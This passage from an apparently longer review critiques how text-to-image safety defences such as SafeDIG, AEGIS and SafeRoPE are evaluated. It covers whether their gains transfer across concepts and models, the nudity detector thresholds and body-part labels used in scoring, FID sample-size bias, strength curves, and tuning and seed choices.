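| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 29.63 (68.00) | 16.23 (44.71) | 45.71 (77.79) | 25.69 (55.36) |

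The share of unsafe pictures from sexual prompts fell by 52% on FLUX.1 and 45% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For the six source categories, the reductions ranged from 32% to 59% on FLUX.1 and from 41% to 48% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Unsafe pictures from the new category fell about as much as those from the old ones, which fits the idea that the harms share features. The result would also fit if SafeDIG disturbs the model in a general way that makes every kind of harm less likely.

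Sexual content was not completely new to SafeDIG, either. The team retrained the decoder on 64 or 256 samples from this category, and also used data from it for routing and for deciding which features count as harmful. They tested on the full I2P set and describe no held-out portion, so the test may include prompts used to retrain the decoder. Two of the rival defences, ESD and EraseDiff, were trained only on the six source categories. SafeDIG's lead over them on sexual content could therefore come from its additional data.

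### What the target data added

Xue and colleagues also measured how well the autoencoder works without any data from the new category. They intervened in FLUX.1's text encoder, a double-stream block and a single-stream block. The double-stream blocks use separate weights for text and image tokens, and the single-stream blocks that follow them use the same weights for both. They then repeated the experiment with violence as the new category. These are the percentages of unsafe pictures in the new category.

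| Position | Sexual, no target data | Sexual, with target data | Violence, no target data | Violence, with target data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 16.49 | – | 23.65 | – |
| Text encoder | 13.93 | 12.94 | 18.90 | 17.69 |
| Double-stream block | 16.17 | 11.79 | 18.36 | 17.90 |
| Single-stream block | 15.88 | 14.69 | 21.90 | 29.59 |

For sexual content, the double-stream block gave the best final result, but the autoencoder trained on the other six harms lowered the rate by only 0.3 points. Retraining the decoder with sexual-content data lowered it by another 4.4. This seems to strongly support attributing the improvement to the training data.

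Retraining the decoder on sexual content complicates that reading because it also lowered the rate for violence at the same block, from 23.61% to 17.91%, and the rates for the other five harms. Examples of nudity seem unlikely to have taught the decoder so much about violence. The original autoencoder may have been poor, and any further training might have improved it, especially since a fifth of the retraining data came from the source categories. Retraining the decoder on the same amount of additional source data would test this.

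The violence experiment had the opposite result. Without target data, intervening at the double-stream block reduced the share of violent pictures from 23.65% to 18.36%, and adding target data reduced it by less than another half a percentage point. This is SafeDIG's best evidence for transfer between concepts. But some I2P prompts have more than one label, so the source categories, which included shocking content, may have contained violent prompts.

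Training may also vary considerably from run to run. The two autoencoders trained without target data at the double-stream block shared five of their six training categories, but the overall unsafe rate was 24.25% with one and 19.17% with the other. The team used a single random seed, so they can't tell how much of this five-point gap is due to the categories. Neither experiment is conclusive, because the gap is larger than the 4.4 points that the target data added for sexual content.

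Comparing positions gives some evidence that location matters, because the team used the same kind of data at each one. When the target was violence, retraining the decoder at the single-stream block made the model less safe than having no defence. Xue and colleagues think the later blocks are too closely involved in rendering the picture for steering to work reliably. However, they tested only one block of each type, and the interventions disturbed the pictures by different amounts. In the sexual-content experiment, the FID was 1.44 for the text encoder, 6.36 for the double-stream block and 11.89 for the single-stream block. The later intervention may have been worse because it was stronger.

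Training on data from the target category doesn't guarantee success, either. When the team retrained the decoder on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the share of unsafe images on that set fell only from 15.49% to 13.32% at the double-stream block, and rose slightly at the other two positions.

### More than half the gain without the transferred features

SafeDIG's component ablation raises a further doubt about crediting its success to transferable features. The table gives the percentages of unsafe pictures on FLUX.1.

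| Version | Sexual | All categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 16.49 | 24.74 |
| Sparse features at a fixed double-stream block, no routing | 11.79 | 18.93 |
| Routing, no transferred sparse features | 11.97 | 16.86 |
| Full SafeDIG | 7.98 | 11.51 |

The version without the transferred features achieved 53% of the full reduction for sexual content and 60% across all categories. This is puzzling because the main text describes routing as only choosing a position and an operation, which could not make a picture safer without something to apply there. A possible explanation is in an appendix, which describes a score for how closely a prompt resembles a list of safety concepts, and a rule for allowing the prompt, "detoxing" it or dropping it. If this version uses that rule, more than half of SafeDIG's gain could come from a text filter, and the reduction across seven harms would be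 weak evidence of what those harms share inside the model.

A failed transfer could sometimes be better evidence for a mechanism than a successful one. Huang and colleagues found that nudity and violence activate different sets of heads. If those heads are specific to their concepts, pushing the nudity heads away from "A photo of a nude person" should do little to stop violent pictures. If violence fell as much as nudity, the push would probably be having a more general effect. The team had everything needed to test this but did not report doing so.

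### Unseen models

AEGIS also works on other image models, but the heads found in one model do not transfer to another, so Huang and colleagues have to repeat the search in each model, using unsafe examples. Researchers could likewise retrain ESD on another model, and its success there would not show that it had found a mechanism.

The procedure worked almost as well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on version 1.4, but much less well on FLUX.1-dev. These are the unsafe-image rates on visual synonym prompts, in per cent.

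| Model | Nudity, undefended | Nudity, AEGIS | Violence, undefended | Violence, AEGIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98 | 3 | 65 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 54 | 2 | 51 | 4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 85.39 | 39.70 | 57.85 | 26.28 |

On FLUX.1, AEGIS removed only about half of the unsafe pictures for both concepts. It did better on explicit prompts for nudity, where the rate of unsafe pictures fell from 37.00% to 13.43%, and on MMA-Diffusion, where it fell from 39.00% to 7.46%. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate fell from 86.32% to 47.76%. AEGIS still did much better than the other defences the team tried on FLUX.1. For nudity on visual synonyms, the next-best result was 67.16%, from a negative prompt (a second text input that lists what the model should avoid).

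The exact size of these reductions is uncertain. Every nudity rate for a defended FLUX.1 model, except AEGIS's 39.70%, corresponds to a whole number of images out of 67. The undefended rates fit sets of 100, 95 and 89 prompts, so the team may have compared different prompts before and after adding the defenses. For violence on Ring-A-Bell, the undefended rate is 86.32%, which is the same as for nudity and impossible with 235 prompts, so the reported drop to 12.34% is best ignored.

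The weaker result on FLUX.1 has at least two possible explanations. Nudity may depend on more heads, or on other parts of the model, so that no small group of heads controls it. Or the push may have been too weak. AEGIS left image quality on FLUX.1 practically unchanged (FID 67.56, compared with 67.49 for the undefended model), so there was probably room for a stronger push. Repeating the test with one would help distinguish the two explanations.

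### Moving learned rotations between models

Yang and colleagues ran a stricter test with SafeRoPE, which rotates query and key vectors in selected heads. They learned the rotations on FLUX.1-dev and applied them unchanged to FLUX.1-schnell, a version that needs only five generation steps. They also learned new rotations on schnell, so the loss from transferring the original ones can be measured. The table's last column gives the reduction from the transferred rotations as a share of the reduction from the new ones.

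| Concept and prompts | Undefended | Rotations moved from dev | Rotations learned on schnell | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity, I2P | 6.9% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 67% |
| Nudity, Unsafe-1K | 41.9% | 23.6% | 14.6% | 67% |
| Blood | 34.2% | 16.4% | 13.7% | 87% |
| Van Gogh style | 41.1% | 39.7% | 24.6% | 8% |

Moving the rotations preserved two thirds of the benefit for nudity and most of it for blood, but almost none for Van Gogh's style. The nudity rotations from dev also lowered the score for how well harmless pictures match their captions from 89.0 to 85.7, while the rotations learned on schnell lowered it only to 88.9.

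Random rotations produced 80% of SafeRoPE's reduction for blood on FLUX.1-dev, so the rotations moved to schnell might reduce blood there simply because almost any rotation would. The result for nudity on Unsafe-1K is more informative. Random rotations produced only 15% of that reduction on dev, so the 67% that remained after the move to schnell probably reflects something learned in training. Testing random rotations on schnell would make this comparison direct, but the team ran them only on dev.

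Even successful transfer between these models is limited evidence for a mechanism. Both are distilled from the same larger model, FLUX.1-pro, which means they were trained to reproduce its behaviour with less computation. Similar heads may therefore do similar work in both, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but many other learned changes might transfer too. A useful control would be to train ESD on FLUX.1-dev, add the resulting weight changes to schnell and measure how much of the benefit remains. If ESD also kept about two thirds of its effect on nudity, the transfer would show how similar the two models are and would not specifically support SafeRoPE's choice of heads.

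## Can the measurements carry the comparison?

Three teams report very different unsafe-image rates for the same model, FLUX.1-dev without any defence, on I2P's sexual prompts. Huang and colleagues found 37.0%, Yang and colleagues 10.3%, and Xue and colleagues 16.5%, or 44.6% when they counted prompts instead of images. These gaps are larger than many of the gains developers credit to a mechanism.

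### Where the different rates come from

| | Huang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 300, drawn from those above a cut-off for inappropriateness | 854 explicit prompts | All prompts labelled sexual |
| Detector | NudeNet | NudeNet | NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images |
| Confidence NudeNet needs | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
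| Body parts counted | Nine, including feet, armpits and bellies | Explicit ones only | Those on an unspecified list |
| Images per prompt | Apparently one | Apparently one | Ten |

No team varied these choices one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes, but the direction of each effect is fairly clear. Huang and colleagues filtered their prompts, set the lowest threshold and counted mild exposure, all of which should raise the rate. Yang and colleagues set the highest threshold and counted fewer body parts, which should lower it. Xue and colleagues added a second detector, which can only raise the rate, but did not filter their prompts.

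NudeNet has no standard detection threshold. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses 0.45, while *Beyond Text Prompts* and *GEM* (2026) use 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false alarms at lower values.

The list of body parts counted as nudity can matter just as much. If it includes armpits, an image of a person in a sleeveless top can count as a successful attack. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), armpits account for 485 of an undefended model's 1,042 "nudity" detections on I2P, and armpits, bellies and feet together make up 68%. The same three labels make up 47% in Huang and colleagues' I2P test of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

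Counting prompts instead of images can even change whether a defence seems to work. If every image had an independent 16.5% chance of being unsafe, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten would be

$$1-(1-0.165)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

The actual share was 44.6%, so the unsafe images cluster in certain prompts. A defence can reduce the number of unsafe images while spreading them over more prompts. In Xue and colleagues' tests of FLUX.1-dev on all of I2P, SAeUron lowered the share of images that were unsafe from 24.7% to 21.0% but raised the share of prompts that produced unsafe images from 54.0% to 57.3%. The share of prompts is more relevant to a service whose users can retry a prompt until they get the image they want.

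### When detector errors favour one defence

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, define a model's risk using an ideal indicator, which equals 1 exactly when a picture shows the unwanted concept. In practice researchers have only a detector. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. If the true unsafe-image rate is $r$, the measured rate is

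$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

If two defences have the same $s$ and $f$, the measured gap between them is $(s-f)(r_1-r_2)$. The errors shrink the gap but don't change the order for any useful detector, meaning one with $s>f$. The order can change if the errors depend on the defence. For example, one defence might turn nudes into people in swimwear and another might turn them into landscapes. Both would remove the nudity, but NudeNet would flag the first defence's images far more often.

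Researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by labelling some pictures themselves. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a stricter rule that counts a picture as nude only if LlavaGuard answers "yes" strongly enough to two questions, and either its first answer is especially strong or NudeNet's confidence reaches 0.70. On 83 labelled pictures, this rule raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 nude ones. The thresholds were chosen on those same pictures, so the true error rates are probably somewhat higher.

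AEGIS's results depend heavily on the choice of labels. The table shows the number of NudeNet detections in Huang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last four columns exclude detections of armpits, bellies and feet. Receler is a defence that adds small trained modules to the model.

| Defence | Visual synonyms, all nine labels | Visual synonyms, six labels | I2P, six labels | Ring-A-Bell, six labels | MMA-Diffusion, six labels |
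| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 252 | 122 | 166 | 193 | 1,198 |
| AEGIS | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| ConceptPrune | 15 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| CAD | 15 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 82 |
| Receler | 20 | 5 | 17 | 3 | 342 |
| AdvUnlearn | 26 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the shorter list, ConceptPrune ties with AEGIS on visual synonyms, the prompts AEGIS was built for. AdvUnlearn, which selects no heads, is two detections behind AEGIS on that set and level with or ahead of it on the other three. One picture can contain several detections, so these counts don't convert directly into unsafe-image rates. But most of AEGIS's lead on visual synonyms under the longer list comes from mild exposure. AEGIS still leads ConceptPrune and CAD on MMA-Diffusion, and it still has better utility than AdvUnlearn.

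An easy precaution is to score the same pictures with several detectors, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* does with NudeNet, Q16 and a vision-language model. It cautions that a low rate of flagged pictures doesn't establish that the pictures still show the requested scene, and that detectors may disagree because their severity thresholds differ. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, built a data set for training a new detector. Most of the ten erasure methods they re-evaluated had trouble, especially with preserving other content and resisting attacks.

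Detectors can also miss harm. Xue and colleagues caution that very low rates for unusual categories may reflect a detector's blind spots rather than a safe model.

### Why FID is higher with fewer images

Huang and colleagues measured an FID of 68.58 for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, using pictures generated from 1,000 captions. Nguyen and colleagues measured 14.13 for the same model, using pictures generated from 30,000 captions.

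FID converts each picture into a list of features, then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated batch ($g$) with those of the reference batch ($r$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

The standard version of FID uses 2,048 features. A batch of 1,000 pictures can vary in at most 999 independent directions, so its estimated variance is zero in more than half of the 2,048 dimensions. FID counts this as a difference from the reference batch, even if the model is perfect.

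A case with two features shows the effect. Suppose the generated and real pictures both have a variance of 1 in each feature, so the true FID is 0. A tiny sample happens to vary only in the first feature, with an estimated variance of 2 there and 0 in the second. The total variance is correct, but the second term of the formula is now

$$2+2-2\sqrt{2} \approx 1.17$$

Random error in the mean raises the score as well, because the formula squares it and errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

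If this excess is inversely proportional to the number of pictures, the two published scores imply an FID of about 12 with unlimited pictures and 17.9 with 10,000. The AdvUnlearn team measured 16.70 with 10,000, so sample size probably explains most of the difference between the teams.

By the same estimate, about 56 of the 68.58 points come from the small sample. Much of this excess cancels when every defence uses the same captions, but some remains because it also depends on how varied a model's pictures are. Random noise remains too. In Huang and colleagues' nudity tests, six of the rival results have an FID 0.2 to 1.3 points better than the undefended model's, and it seems unlikely that six safety methods really improved ordinary photographs.

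AEGIS's FID lead over the retrained rivals on nudity is about the size of this noise, but its 3.8-point lead over retrained ESD on violence is well above it. Repeating the test with several sets of 1,000 captions would measure the noise properly. Using 30,000 captions would remove most of the excess, but would take about 33 hours per defence at AEGIS's speed.

### Comparing curves instead of single settings

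Most defences have a strength setting, and stronger settings usually make a model safer but make harmless pictures somewhat worse. Huang and colleagues tested one rival defence, SLD, at three strengths. SLD comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* and steers each denoising step away from a written description of unsafe content. These are the results for violence on visual synonym prompts.

| | Defence | Unsafe-image rate | CLIP score |
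| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | None | 0.65 | 30.85 |
| W | SLD, weak | 0.54 | 30.73 |
| M | SLD, medium | 0.32 | 30.17 |
| S | SLD, strong | 0.05 | 29.44 |
| E | ESD | 0.30 | 30.57 |
| A | AEGIS | 0.00 | 30.66 |

The best position in the plot is the top left.

```
CLIP score
30.8 |                                W      N
30.6 |A                 E
30.4 |
30.2 |                   M
30.0 |
29.8 |
29.6 |
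29.4 |   S
     +------------------------------------------
      0       0.15     0.30     0.45     0.60
                  unsafe-image rate
```

A developer who wanted SLD to beat ESD could report only the strong version, which is much safer, or only the weak one, which has a better CLIP score. Comparing them at the same unsafe-image rate removes this freedom. ESD's rate is 0.30, and a straight line between SLD's medium and strong settings gives a CLIP score at that rate of

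$$30.17 - \frac{0.32-0.30}{0.32-0.05}\,(30.17-29.44) \approx 30.12$$

ESD is therefore about 0.45 points better at equal safety. The straight line is an approximation, and testing more strengths would make it more accurate.

AEGIS does better than ESD on both measures here, so that comparison doesn't need a curve. Comparing AEGIS with retrained ESD on nudity does need one, because each defence does better on one measure.

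Differences between settings of one method can also be larger than differences between methods. *GEM* reports eight settings of one defence, with FIDs from 3.85 to 9.72. Their CLIP scores average about 0.30 and differ by only 0.005, so a developer who looked only at CLIP would miss most of the variation.

### Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

Huang and colleagues wrote five harmless lookalikes for each concept. On these, AEGIS's CLIP score was 2.2 points higher than the undefended model's for nudity and 1.5 points higher for violence.

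AEGIS must have changed these pictures, because otherwise its scores would equal those of the undefended model. Perhaps pushing a half-human figure away from bare skin makes it look more like the mannequin in the prompt, which would be a real benefit. But on ordinary captions the same setting lowers the CLIP score by 0.64. Chance is another possibility, since an 11-point rise on one prompt and no change on the other four would produce the whole improvement for nudity.

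Five prompts can establish little about the change in CLIP score. If the change had a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the 95% confidence interval for an average of five would be about ±2.5 points, more than the observed gain of 2.2. With 200 prompts, it would be about ±0.3.

CLIP may also be the wrong measure for this test. The answer to a direct question, such as whether the picture shows a chef chopping tomatoes, would be easier to interpret. *Robust Concept Erasure* already uses a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about whether certain objects appear.

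Harmless lookalikes are hard to identify from their wording alone. Huang and colleagues use "spilled dark red paint" as an attack and "ketchup" as a harmless prompt, although neither describes anything violent. The prompts differ in what the undefended model draws, which can vary with the random starting noise, so researchers should check that model's pictures before labelling a prompt. Running the detector on the harmless lookalikes would also give an estimate of $f$ where false alarms are most likely.

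### Tuning, random seeds and default settings

If Huang and colleagues chose AEGIS's settings on the test prompts, luck could have improved the result. Suppose ten settings all have a true unsafe-image rate of 5%. On 89 prompts, each would average 4.5 unsafe images, but the best of ten independent results would average only 1.6. Real settings tested on the same prompts give similar results, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still matter because AEGIS's reported result is only three unsafe images. Choosing the settings on other prompts would avoid the problem.

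The team also reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting noise. Xue and colleagues give the $k$th picture for prompt $i$ the seed $42+i+k$. Fixed seeds make comparisons more precise, because each defence starts from the same noise. But under this rule neighbouring prompts share most of their seeds, and the 47,030 pictures use only 4,712 different seeds. A second run with new seeds would show how much the rates depend on them. For a defence that involves training, researchers should repeat the training as well.

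Settings chosen for one model may work badly on another. Xue and colleagues had to adapt all four methods they compared with SafeDIG, because none was designed for diffusion transformers. One of these, SAFREE, which removes unsafe meaning from the prompt's text vectors, lowered the share of unsafe images from 45.7% to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but raised it from 24.7% to 30.1% on FLUX.1-dev. SAFREE may be unsuited to FLUX.1, or it may have been adapted poorly. If it was adapted poorly, SafeDIG's lead over it on FLUX.1 is partly due to SAFREE's settings.

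Yang and colleagues' tests of SafeRoPE show how much a single setting can matter. With their chosen number of unsafe directions per head, SafeRoPE lowered the rate on I2P from 10.3% with no defence to 7.0%. The rate was 10.4% with two directions and 11.1% with ten. A rival team that had picked either of those numbers would have concluded that SafeRoPE does not help on I2P prompts.
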